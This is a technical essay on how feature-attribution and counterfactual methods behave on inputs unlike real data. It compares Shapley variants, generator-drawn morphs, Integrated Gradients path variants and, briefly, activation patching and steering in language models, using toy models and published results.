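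ManifoldShap also resisted the attack of Slack and colleagues on the defendant and crime data, where it ranked race as the top feature for most records. But the setup favoured ManifoldShap, because the model switched to the harmless rule exactly at the edge of the region *Z* that ManifoldShap used, and a regulator would have to guess where that edge was.

Neither compromise helps when features are perfectly tied. For the model $f(x) = x_1$ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input for Joint Baseline, the methods give:

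| Method | What it does with the splice (1, 0) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-data | Counts it like any other input | 0.5 | 0 |
| On-data | Never constructs it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joint Baseline | Multiplies its output by a density of zero | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ManifoldShap | Discards it as outside the region | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As with the ears and muzzles, only inputs outside the data distribution can show which feature the model uses. A method that excludes those inputs cannot identify the feature, however it weights the rest. Compromises can help only when the features sometimes occur separately in real data.

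### Which question does each side answer?

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that neither kind of Shapley value is better in general. They find that one does better in credit risk modelling and the other in biological discovery.

The off-data method shows what the model would return if one entry changed and the others stayed the same. It suits a programmer who wants to know which inputs the code reads, or a tester who expects strange inputs. On-data scores show how learning a fact about a real case would change one's expectation of the model's output. They suit someone who wants to know whether decisions about real people vary with their sex or race, directly or indirectly. ManifoldShap, like the off-data method, measures the effect of changing an entry, but it considers only changes that leave the input realistic. Joint Baseline scores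 show which features make an input both high-scoring and typical, which is a less natural question.

A viewer of a morph usually wants to know how the model treats real cases, but the strip shows what the model returns when someone moves an input along a line of their own choosing. In the circle example, the strip shows a difference between *f* and *g*. That difference is useful to a tester, but it misleads a viewer who wants to compare the two models on real inputs, where they do not differ at all.

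## When a generator draws the in-between images, does the explanation describe the model or the generator?

If a classifier's scores mean little for inputs unlike the data, one remedy is to keep the in-between inputs near the data, which for images usually means using a generator. But researchers train most generators without reference to the classifier, even though the viewer of a morph wants to learn only about the classifier.

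### Encode, move, decode, query

A decoded morph takes four operations: encoding the photographs *a* and *b* with *E*, moving between their latent vectors, decoding with the generator *G*, and querying the classifier *f*. The classifier also guides the choice of vectors in a search for a counterfactual, but it never affects the image the generator draws from a given vector.

Errors can enter as early as the encoding. Write $\hat a = G(E(a))$ for the generator's reconstruction of *a*, and likewise $\hat b$. The difference in score between the two real photographs then splits into three parts:

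$$f(b) - f(a) = \big[f(\hat a) - f(a)\big] + \big[f(\hat b) - f(\hat a)\big] + \big[f(b) - f(\hat b)\big]$$

The morph shows only the change in score between the two reconstructions. If the real dog has a cat score of 0.02 and the real cat 0.98, but their reconstructions score 0.30 and 0.75, the morph accounts for 0.45 of a difference of 0.96. The remaining 0.51 comes from details that the reconstructions lost, so no picture in the strip can show them. Anyone can check for this gap by scoring both the original photographs and their reconstructions.

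The move through latent space brings in a different error, because features that went together in the generator's training data tend to change together in its pictures. Take the animals with ear shape *u* and muzzle length *v* again, and suppose that a generator has learned to draw them as

$$G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1 + 0.1\,z_2,\ \ z_1 - 0.1\,z_2).$$

Here $z_1$ changes ears and muzzle together, while $z_2$ weakly pulls them apart. The classifier uses only the ears, so $f(u, v) = u$. A search among the animals themselves would follow the gradient $\nabla f = (1, 0)$ and change only the ears. A search in latent space follows the steepest rise of the score there, and with *J* for the table of how fast each feature changes with each latent entry, the animal changes in the direction

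$$J J^{\top} \nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 \\ 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The muzzle moves 98% as far as the ears, although the classifier ignores it. For a classifier that uses only the muzzle, the two distances swap, so the two morphs again look alike. The generator can draw a cat's ears on a dog's muzzle (at $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 5$), but the search hardly moves in that direction.

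Decoding also leaves out any feature the generator cannot draw. If a classifier relies on a watermark and the generator learned from unmarked photographs, the search must either fail or change the label through some other feature, and the viewer will attribute the change to that feature. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) lists visual artifacts, missing objects and inherited biases among the known problems of generated counterfactuals.

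The query itself is exact, but people can misread the curve of scores. Along a path *z*(*t*), the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{d}{dt} f\big(G(z(t))\big) = \nabla f \cdot J\,\dot z,$$

which multiplies the classifier's sensitivity to the picture by the speed at which the picture changes. If the score rises by 10 for each unit of ear shape and the generator changes the ears by 0.1 per step, the score rises by 1 per step. A classifier a tenth as sensitive gives the same curve when the generator moves ten times as fast. Generators also tend to change their pictures gradually because of how people train them. A variational autoencoder (VAE), for example, consists of an encoder and a generator that learn together to reproduce images, with a penalty that packs the latent vectors into one cloud so that neighbouring vectors give similar pictures. Its morphs would look smooth even if the classifier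 applied a hard cut-off.

### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues use a single handwritten digit to show how much depends on the generator. They trained a simple network on MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, until it labelled over 90% of the test images correctly. Then they picked a random 9, which the network had labelled correctly, and used three published methods to turn it into a 7.

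All three fit one scheme. The method looks for a vector *z*′ that minimises

$$\text{loss}\big(f(G(z')),\ \text{``seven''}\big) + \lambda\,\text{cost}\big(G(z')\big),$$

where the loss is small when the classifier gives "seven" a high probability, and the cost penalises unwanted changes. The method of Wachter and colleagues has no generator, so *z*′ is the image itself, and its cost is the distance from the original 9. The method of Schut and colleagues also edits the pixels directly. It drops the cost and pushes the classifier towards high confidence, on the assumption that a classifier with reliable confidence will be most confident about realistic digits. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a VAE on the data and searches its latent space, so every candidate is something the VAE can draw.

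The network gave each result a very high probability of being a 7. Wachter's result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and Schut's looked like an adversarial example. REVISE produced by far the most plausible 7. Since all three are valid, validity can't show which one best explains the network. Altmeyer and colleagues doubt that the REVISE image is the best explanation, because it no longer depends only on the classifier.

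The barely changed 9 doesn't show what a 7 looks like, but it does show that this network will switch from 9 to 7 after changes that people can hardly see. The REVISE picture hides that weakness. It shows only that the network labels a seven-like image "seven", which was already likely given its test accuracy above 90%.

The classifier guides REVISE's search through the images the VAE can draw, so the resulting 7 depends on both models. A viewer can't tell which visible changes come from the classifier's guidance and which from the VAE's limited range. Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo, doesn't use the VAE and relies instead on what the classifier has learned about the data. This example covers one digit and one deliberately ordinary network, so it shows that the three methods can disagree this badly, but not how often they do.

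### What can be credited to the classifier?

The strips in *Bayes-TrEx* look like morphs, but no path joins their pictures. For each requested pair of scores, such as 0.6 for "8" and 0.4 for "9", the method draws separate samples from a VAE's latent space, with probabilities

$$p(z \mid \text{requested scores}) \ \propto\ p(z)\; p\big(\text{requested scores} \mid G(z)\big).$$

The factor *p*(*z*) measures how commonly the VAE produces the picture. The other factor is large when the classifier's scores are close to the requested ones. A column therefore shows what the VAE usually produces among the pictures that get those scores.

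From 8 to 9, the bottom circle generally shrinks to a stroke. *Bayes-TrEx* presents this as an insight into the classifier because it is the key difference between the two digits. But the VAE's training data contains the same difference, so any classifier that separates 8s from 9s would probably get a similar strip, whatever feature it uses. The same goes for the sleeves and legs in the series from T-shirt to trousers. The scores do describe the classifier, and they can rule out some explanations of it. If a feature varies freely among pictures in the same column, that feature alone does not determine the score. Features that the pictures in a column share are weaker evidence about the classifier, because they may come from the VAE.

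A further experiment suggests that without the VAE, the method might rarely produce the middle columns. The VAE's images were much less realistic than those of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the VAE scored 72 for digits and 88 for clothing, against 12 and 29 for the GAN. Using the VAE, the method found images that the classifier scored evenly between two labels for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, but it rarely found any using the GAN.

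Either the GAN made the search too difficult, or the classifier rarely gives ambiguous predictions for sharp images. To find out which, the researchers trained a second classifier to give ambiguous predictions between each digit and the next. The search then succeeded for all ten pairs with the same GAN, so they concluded that the original classifier rarely gives such predictions for sharp, realistic digits. Its predictions on real test images support this conclusion, since only 12 of 10,000 digits got between 40% and 60% for two labels.

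This is a real finding about the classifier, but the strip gives the opposite impression. A viewer who sees an 8 gradually become a 9 may suppose that the classifier is unsure about a wide range of images between them. On realistic digits, the classifier mostly jumps from one answer to the other, and the gradual middle of the strip consists largely of blurry images that the VAE generated.

### When both networks learn from the same pictures

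A better generator doesn't necessarily help if it has learned the same accidental patterns as the classifier. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* to explain why they want guarantees that don't rest on a model of the data. In their system, one network picks out part of an image as evidence for the right label, another picks out a part that might suggest the wrong one, and a classifier has to decide after seeing only one of these parts.

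The criticism targets methods that keep one part of an image and have a generator fill in the rest. Suppose a faulty classifier labels any image containing water "ship". To test whether the ship matters, someone erases everything around it and has the generator fill the gap. Every ship in the dataset is at sea, so the generator paints the water back in. The classifier still answers "ship", and it appears to be recognizing the ship when it is responding only to the water. In another example, many horse photographs carry a small tag naming their source. A generator trained on them adds the tag to any horse, so a classifier that looks only for the tag appears to be recognizing the horse.

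Such a generator over-represents correlations, because it reproduces patterns in the dataset as if they always held in the world. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this hides the very faults an explanation should reveal. Filling the gaps with independent random noise causes the opposite problem. If someone keeps a cat-shaped patch of an entirely black image and fills the rest with noise, the result shows a cat that wasn't in the original, and the classifier may detect it. These are illustrations, so they don't establish how often either error occurs.

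The problem is slightly different in a morph from a horse to a cow. The tag fades along with the mane, so an alert viewer can at least see that the tag is one of many features the classifier might be using. A generator trained on other pictures would break the link between horses and tags, but it may never have learned to draw a tag, in which case the morph would not show the classifier's reliance on tags.

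### Training the generator together with the classifier

Another approach is to make the generator part of the model from the start. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduces a network that encodes an image, measures the squared distance from its latent vector to each of several learned vectors called prototypes, and computes the label from those distances. A generator trained at the same time turns each prototype into a picture. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea using a VAE with several prototypes per class. It also shows the images generated between pairs of prototypes, including two different forms of the digit 2, and a 2 and a 7.

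This fixes several of the faults. The classifier uses the prototypes in every prediction, so they are part of the model rather than an outside guess about it. The path between two prototypes runs through the space in which the classifier measures distance, and because it starts and ends at the prototypes, no photographs have to be reconstructed. The classifier computes similarity from distance, so if similarity to the "2" prototype falls steadily along the path while similarity to the "7" prototype rises, that is a fact about the classifier. The loss of accuracy can be small or nil. ProtoVAE labelled 99.4% of MNIST digits correctly and 84.6% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, against 99.2% and 83.9% for an ordinary network with the same encoder.

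Li and colleagues also make their images realistic in a different way from REVISE. They added a training penalty that pulls each prototype towards the latent vector of at least one training image, and when they removed it, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. The penalty changes the prototypes that the classifier uses, whereas REVISE leaves the classifier unchanged and restricts only the pictures.

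Even with joint training, the generator's drawings may not reflect how the model makes its predictions. The model predicts a label from the distances between the encoder's output and the prototypes, without using the generator. Replacing the generator with one that draws every prototype as a teapot would not change a single prediction. Training does tie the generator to the encoder, since the two must reproduce the training images together, but Gautam and colleagues concede that their explanations of whole classes can be only as good as the generator.

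Even with joint training, a prototype's picture can be a poor guide to its role in the network. One prototype from Li and colleagues looks like a 2, but its weights were −2.69 for "2", −4.14 for "8" and −4.82 for "7". A negative weight in their network means that distance from the prototype counts against a class, so distance from this one counted more heavily against 7 and 8 than against 2. Li and colleagues suggest that the prototype would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden and like an 8 if two of its ends were joined. That may be right, but the picture alone would probably not have suggested it.

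Blur is also easy to misread, because a detail can vanish when classification doesn't require it, when the generator draws badly, or when one prototype has to cover too many different images. Li and colleagues found that prototypes of clothing lacked stripes and collars, which they took as a sign that the network had found outlines more useful than fine detail. Gautam and colleagues similarly regard blur as a sign that a prototype captures the true average of a group of images. But both generators learned by minimising squared error, which favours an average whenever a latent vector doesn't specify a detail. Gautam and colleagues also report that adding prototypes reduces the blur, which suggests that at least part of it comes from making one prototype cover too many different images.

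Sometimes the architecture makes it possible to check such a reading. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise the angle of a car, and concluded that colour was unimportant because all eleven prototypes came out in the same average colour. Suppose that colour occupies its own entries in the latent vector, and that an unusual colour adds the same amount *c* to a car's squared distance from every prototype. Since the score of class *k* is $\sum_j W_{kj} d_j$, where $d_j$ is the squared distance to prototype *j* and *W* holds the weights, colour adds $c \sum_j W_{kj}$ to it. If the weights have the same sum for every class, all scores shift equally and the probabilities stay the same, so colour is irrelevant. If the sums differ, colour can change the answer even though the prototypes all have the same colour. The pictures are consistent with both cases, so telling them apart requires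 checking the weights.

### Diffusion models draw better, but the question remains

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, generators that start from noise and remove it in many small steps. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, compared five diffusion-based methods on classifiers trained to have a known fault. In one task, the label was "blond hair", and gender correctly predicted it in 98% of the training pictures.

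The evaluation counted how often a counterfactual changed both the classifier's label and the label from a copy trained from scratch to imitate it. A counterfactual that changes only the original's label probably exploits an accident of that classifier's weights. In the second task below, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the misleading clue.

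| Method | Blond hair, ordinary network | Blond hair, classifier on top of CLIP | Squares, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20% | 10.5% | 6% |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 12% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| SCE | 92% | cannot be applied | 36% |
| DiDAE (Bender and Morik's own) | 42% | 49% | 17.5% |

The low figures don't distinguish pictures that never changed the original classifier's label from pictures that fooled only that classifier. Even so, three methods with diffusion generators never got past 27%, so a good generator is not enough to produce changes that carry over to other classifiers. SCE also uses diffusion and reached 92%, so diffusion doesn't prevent changes from carrying over. Bender and Morik attribute part of SCE's success to a distillation step that smooths the classifier's gradients, though this step also puts another model between the classifier and the explanation.

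DiDAE shows in detail how little of a picture the classifier may determine. It encodes the image with a pretrained model such as CLIP, and fits a linear surrogate with weights *w* that imitates the classifier on the resulting vectors *z*. It then moves *z* along a chosen direction *v* of length 1 until the surrogate's score has the same size and the opposite sign:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,(w \cdot z)}{w \cdot v}\; v$$

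A diffusion model draws the result. The direction *v*, which determines what visibly changes, comes from an analysis of CLIP's vectors or from labelled attributes. The classifier affects only the length of the step, and only through its surrogate. If $w \cdot z = 1$, the step has length 2 along a direction that matters to the surrogate, with $w \cdot v = 1$, but length 200 along one that the surrogate barely uses, with $w \cdot v = 0.01$. A step of 200 could easily land where the generator has learned nothing. Bender and Morik suspect that some edits do leave the region their generator can handle, and that imperfect encoding smooths away details. Both errors also arise with older generators.

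Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to explaining one black box with another. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, they compare generators with their own method, which doesn't use one, on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. Their method finds the most similar positive image in the training data, extracts the pixel values that are sufficient for its label, and shifts a patch of the negative image towards those values until the label changes.

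On the brain scans, the better version of the patch method changed the label within a modest perceptual distance for 85% of images. The diffusion model also changed labels, but its pictures were much further from the originals. The GAN's were further still. Measured pixel by pixel, each of its counterfactuals differed from its original at least as much as 99% of pairs of different scans differ from each other. On the skin lesions, both generators changed the label for more images than the patch method did once larger changes were allowed.

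The patch method has an advantage on closeness because it stops at the first change of label, but closeness isn't faithfulness. The nearly invisible edit that turned a 9 into a 7 would also score very well. Comparing the counterfactuals with one another is more informative. On the brain scans, the GAN's outputs were much more alike than the original scans, while the diffusion model's were less alike. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a shortcut in the classifier may have contributed to the GAN's uniformity. But the diffusion method explained the same classifier on the same scans and produced the opposite pattern, so the classifier cannot be the whole cause. Exchanging one generator for another is a useful test because it can reveal this.

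## What happens when feature importance is summed along a path of blended inputs?

A heat map over a real photograph may look safer than a morph, because the viewer sees no synthetic picture that could mislead. But the method behind the heat map may have run the classifier on hundreds of synthetic pictures. Integrated Gradients (IG), an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, works this way. It compares an input *x* with a baseline *x*′, a reference input that is supposed to carry no information, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and gives feature *i* the score

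$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The first factor is the distance the feature moves, and the integral is the model's average sensitivity to that feature along the path. Using the sensitivity at the photograph alone would give little credit to the features that raised the classifier's score, because the score barely responds to small changes once it is near its maximum. Averaging over the path avoids this problem.

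In practice, a computer averages over a finite number of blends. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 200 steps in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. With a black baseline, the blends are darkened copies of the photograph, and each pixel's score depends on how the classifier responds to them.

The best-known property of IG is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$. This follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path,

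$$\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{d}{dt} f(x(t)),$$

and adding up the right-hand side from start to finish leaves the difference between the two ends. The argument doesn't require a straight line, so every smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same total. Different paths can divide that total among the features very differently.

### The same total, divided differently

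Take the circle of real inputs again, with *A* = (1, 0) as the baseline and *B* = (0, 1) as the input. The models *f* and *g* have the same scores and gradients everywhere on the circle, but *g* has a bump inside it. At the blend $(1-t,\ t)$, the sensitivities of *g* to its two features are $-1 - 80\,t(1-t)^2$ and $1 - 80\,t^2(1-t)$. Feature 1 falls by 1 and feature 2 rises by 1, so their scores are

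$$1 + 80\int_0^1 t(1-t)^2\,dt = 1 + \tfrac{80}{12} \approx 7.67, \qquad 1 - 80\int_0^1 t^2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - \tfrac{80}{12} \approx -5.67.$$

| Path from *A* to *B* | Scores for *f* | Scores for *g* | Total for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (1, 1) | (7.67, −5.67) | 2 |
| Along the circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

On real inputs, *g* treats the two features exactly as *f* does, but its straight-line scores make feature 1 look like the main contributor and feature 2 look like evidence against *B*'s class. The bump adds 6.67 to one score and subtracts 6.67 from the other, so the total stays correct. Completeness therefore does not guarantee that the scores describe how the model behaves on real data.

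A baseline that is off the data causes a worse problem. The closest thing to a black image here is the centre of the circle, (0, 0), where *f* returns 0 and *g* returns 10. With that baseline, the scores for *B* are (0, 1) under *f* and (0, −9) under *g*. The total is now misleading too, and changing the path can't correct it because every path starts at the centre.

The baseline can also make IG miss important features. A pixel that already has the baseline's value doesn't change along the path, so IG gives it zero importance. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets for which IG with a black baseline marks the jets as unimportant, although they are the objects being classified.

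### Paths shaped by the classifier

Heat maps from IG often have specks of high importance scattered across the background. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traced some of these specks to the straight path. In one of the paper's examples, the score barely changed over the last 70% of the path, but the gradients stayed large because the score was mostly sensitive to changes other than the one along the path. Gradients at neighbouring steps also tended to point the same way, so their effects on irrelevant pixels did not cancel out.

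Their fix, Guided IG, uses the classifier's gradients to choose which pixels move first. At each step, it selects the pixels with the smallest gradients from those that haven't yet reached their final values (10% of them in the experiments) and moves only those towards the photograph.

This works well for *g*. Just inside the circle, *g* is less sensitive to feature 2, so the rule raises feature 2, which moves the path outwards. Just outside, *g* is less sensitive to feature 1, so the rule lowers feature 1, which moves the path back in. With small enough steps, the path follows the circle and the scores are close to (1, 1).

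The path stays near the data only because *g* happens to be steep in the right places. The rule uses no information about which images are realistic, and its intermediate pictures mix finished pixels with pixels that are still black. Because the path could wander too far, Kapishnikov and colleagues added optional anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. On retina scans used to diagnose diabetic eye disease, the version without anchors scored 0.619 for agreement with regions that people had marked, compared with 0.833 for plain IG and 0.863 for the version with 20 anchors.

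Salek and Enguehard's method, Geodesic IG, also depends on the classifier's gradients, but it considers the path as a whole. It defines the length of a path as the total amount by which the score rises and falls along it:

$$L = \int_0^1 \left|\nabla f \cdot \dot{x}(t)\right| dt$$

For *g*, the straight line from *A* to *B* has a length of about 5.2, because the score rises over the bump and then falls again. The path along the circle has a length of 2, the least possible, so a shortest path, or geodesic, avoids the bump. But every path on which the score only rises also has a length of 2, including some that leave the circle. Wherever the classifier is flat, a path can pass through any inputs, however strange, without getting longer.

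Finding a geodesic also takes a lot of computation. For a toy problem with two features, Salek and Enguehard sampled 10,000 points, linked each to its 15 nearest neighbours, and searched for the route with the lowest total weight. That isn't feasible for photographs, so for those they start with the straight line and push it away from steep regions, with a penalty for moving too far. They acknowledge that this only approximates a geodesic. It took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about a second for plain IG.

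They also propose a stricter test than completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. The straight-line scores for *g* fail this test because their absolute values add up to 13.33 instead of 2. They state a theorem that a path passes this test if and only if it is a geodesic.

The theorem appears to be wrong as stated. For $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), every path gives the scores (−1, 2). Their absolute values add to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a geodesic because the output rises along its whole length, yet it fails the test. The example also casts doubt on the test itself, because feature 1 does lower the output, and a method that removed the cancellation would misdescribe the model.

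### Paths shaped by a generator

A generator can keep a path near the data more directly. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) train a VAE and look for the path through its latent space along which the decoded picture changes least in total. They then sum the classifier's gradients over the decoded pictures. The path depends only on the VAE and the two endpoints, not on the classifier.

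This lets the generator's errors into the scores. On any path, feature *i* gets

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}\,dt,$$

where the first factor comes from the classifier and the second from whatever draws the pictures. Suppose that a classifier multiplies ear shape *u* by muzzle length *v*, so that $f(u, v) = uv$, and that the path runs from a typical dog (0, 0) to a typical cat (1, 1). If the generator changes both features together, each gets 0.5. If it finishes the ears before it starts on the muzzle, the ears get 0 and the muzzle gets 1. If it starts with the muzzle, the scores are reversed. The classifier, the endpoints and the total are the same in all three cases, so the generator's drawing order alone determines the credit.

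Zaher and colleagues reduced the mismatch between their VAE and their classifier by training the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. They also added plain black and plain white images to the VAE's training data, because it couldn't otherwise reproduce the baselines. The path therefore stays close to what the classifier saw in training, but the explanations describe this particular classifier, and one trained on ordinary photographs may behave differently on the same pictures.

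Kim and colleagues tested the method on classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. It did worse than plain IG on their main measure in eight of nine combinations of dataset and classifier. This may understate what the method can do, since they ran only two rounds of optimisation for each path.

Their own method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, combines a generator with the guided rule:

1. Encode the photograph and the black baseline with a pretrained VAE.
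2. Decode the current latent vector and measure how strongly the classifier's score responds to each of its entries.
3. Move the 5% of entries with the weakest response towards their values for the photograph, then repeat from step 2.
4. Sum the classifier's gradients over the decoded pictures, with the real photograph and the real baseline put back at the two ends.

The last step makes the scores add up approximately to the right total even though the VAE reconstructs both ends imperfectly. It also makes the path jump from a decoded picture to the photograph at the end, and some credit can come from that jump.

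The decoded pictures are more realistic than those of Guided IG, but many are still unusual. Kim and colleagues checked whether the points on each path fell within the region that real photographs occupy in the classifier's feature space. They found that 57% of the points did with their method, compared with 40% with Guided IG.

The main score also depends on the choice of VAE, ranging from 0.233 to 0.264 across four VAEs with the same classifier. The VAE with the lowest reconstruction error produced the lowest score, below the 0.254 that Guided IG reached without a generator. A generator that reproduces photographs accurately therefore won't necessarily produce good attributions.

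Salek and Enguehard argue that paths tied to the data may obscure a classifier's biases, while paths shaped by the classifier can make them more visible. In an example from Kim and colleagues, however, their method highlighted a watermark that often appeared in photographs of some flower species. This is encouraging, although the highlight alone doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the watermark.

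### What do the reported improvements measure?

Each group reports that its method beats plain IG. The table shows some of the main results and the inputs, besides those on the path, that the classifier receives for each measure. Higher scores are better except where noted.

| Method and measure | Plain IG | Repaired version | Inputs used by the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG: agreement with regions marked by people | 0.655 | 0.712 | None |
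| Guided IG with 20 anchors: score when only the top regions are visible | 0.499 | 0.546 | Partly revealed photographs |
| Geodesic IG: fall in probability when the top pixels are masked | 0.21 | 0.27 | Photographs with up to 65% of pixels masked |
| Manifold IG: error in predicting the effect of large changes (lower is better) | 7.65 | 1.86 | Noisy baselines, in the version that Zaher and colleagues suggest |
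| Manifold IG: similarity of the heat map before and after an attack | 0.48 | 0.91 | Photographs with small hostile changes |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG: insertion score minus deletion score | 0.136 | 0.271 | Photographs with pixels replaced by an average value |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG: change in the heat map as the network's weights become random | 0.073 | 0.625 | Photographs, run through altered networks |

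Only the first measure needs no further inputs, and it tests whether the heat map marks the object that a person would mark. That is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a faithful heat map should score low if the classifier relies on the background. A method can also score well on this measure without using the classifier at all. An edge detector scored 0.610 in the same test. On another set of photographs, it scored 0.606, while plain IG scored 0.557.

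Most of the other measures rely on inputs unlike the real data. Masking a photograph's top-ranked pixels combines a real image with filler, so the result depends partly on how the classifier handles such combinations. In the circle example, replacing either feature of *B* with *A*'s value lowers *f*'s score by 1, which matches the attribution (1, 1), but raises *g*'s score by 9. A masking test would therefore count (1, 1) as a bad explanation of *g*, although it correctly describes how *g* treats real inputs.

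Kim and colleagues try to reduce this problem by taking the difference between two masking scores, insertion and deletion. The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as the most important pixels appear, and the deletion score measures how much confidence remains as they disappear. Subtracting would cancel an error that affected both scores equally. But there is little reason to expect equal errors, because a nearly blank picture with a few important pixels is very different from a nearly complete picture without them.

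Manifold IG had an advantage in the attack tests because the attacks were designed to change the heat maps of plain IG. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their own method. Stability under attack also doesn't show that a method is faithful, since a method that returned the same heat map for every photograph would be perfectly stable.

The randomisation test is more relevant to faithfulness, because an explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier does. Manifold IG scored −0.003 on it, which would make sense for a path that doesn't depend on the classifier. However, two methods whose paths do depend on the classifier also scored below zero, so the choice of path can't fully explain the low score. Passing the test shows that a heat map depends on the network's weights, but the heat map can still assign importance to the wrong pixels.

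Results for Guided IG vary across papers. It beat plain IG in almost all of its original tests on natural images. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it did better than plain IG in six of nine combinations, worse in two, and the same in one. Salek and Enguehard found it slightly worse than plain IG on both of their measures for photographs, though they used only 100 images and reported no confidence intervals. Manifold-Aligned Guided IG has the broadest support so far, with the best main score in eight of Kim and colleagues' nine combinations. This is good evidence that it ranks pixels well for masking tests on those classifiers, but weaker evidence about how the classifiers treat intact photographs.

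### Is an attribution more faithful if it points along the data?

Even a path that never leaves the data may not be enough. The circular path repaired the scores for *g* because *g* and *f* have the same gradients on the circle. A third model doesn't share those gradients:

$$h(x) = x_2 - x_1 + 10\,(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2)$$

*h* gives the same score as *f* to every real input. But *h* is the sum of one function of $x_1$ and another of $x_2$, so every path from *A* to *B* gives the same attribution, (11, −9). The four repairs change only the path, so none of them can change this attribution.

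The difference comes from the gradient of *h* at real inputs. Part of it points along the circle, from one real input to another, and the rest points towards the centre, away from the data. Removing the part that points towards the centre before summing along the circle gives (1, 1) for both *f* and *h*.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how large the first part is for real classifiers. At any point on the data manifold, the tangent space consists of the directions in which a small change keeps the input realistic. For an attribution *E*, they computed

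$$\frac{\lVert \text{projection of } E \text{ onto the tangent space} \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert},$$

which is 1 if *E* lies entirely along the data and 0 if it points straight off it. To know the tangent space exactly, they used a VAE with ten latent entries to generate a dataset of handwritten digits, each with 1,024 pixels, and trained a classifier on those. A random attribution would score about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$.

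The raw gradient scored 0.31 on average, and multiplying it by the pixel values raised this to 0.40. Integrated gradients was also better aligned than the raw gradient across six datasets. The largest gain came from training the classifier to resist adversarial examples, which raised the raw gradient's score to 0.68.

They then asked people to compare attributions. For the digits, participants preferred the part of an attribution along the data to the part pointing off it in all 580 comparisons. When participants compared different attributions for the same digit, they chose the better-aligned one 315 times out of 458. For small colour photographs, they judged in 217 of 253 comparisons that the method with better average alignment highlighted the object better.

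These results support Bordt and colleagues' main claim that alignment makes attributions look meaningful to people. The researchers also take the last comparison as evidence that aligned attributions are more explanatory. This is harder to accept because participants could judge whether a highlight fitted the object without knowing anything about the classifier, so their answers concern plausibility.

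Increasing alignment can make an attribution less accurate. For the earlier model that uses only the first of two identical features, the gradient is (1, 0), which is correct but has an alignment of only 0.71. Projecting the gradient onto the data gives (0.5, 0.5), which raises the alignment to 1 but, like on-data Shapley values, gives half the credit to the unused feature.

Projection protects against the kind of hidden difference that separates *h* from *f*, and Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to defend explanations against models whose behavior had been altered away from the data. But projection can also hide a problem with the classifier, because a low alignment score for the raw gradient means that the classifier responds strongly to changes that no real photograph would undergo.

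## Do the same problems arise when a language model's internal activations are interpolated?

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. No word lies 40% of the way from "very" to "in", so researchers who want something between two texts interpolate the network's internal activations, which are lists of numbers. Most of the same problems arise as with images, and unrealistic blends are harder to spot. People can see that a pixel blend is a double exposure, but they can't tell by looking at a list of 4,096 numbers whether a real text could have produced it.

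An activation is a list of numbers that a network computes at some point while processing an input. Most language models keep one running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, 32 layers add to a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and the final vector at the last token determines the prediction.

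Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In the usual design, which *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes, researchers run the model on an altered text, replace the activations at one layer with those from the original text, and see whether the original output returns. If it does, that layer probably matters for the output. Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. A patched run is therefore a splice of two runs, and steering by increasing amounts produces a morph along a straight line.

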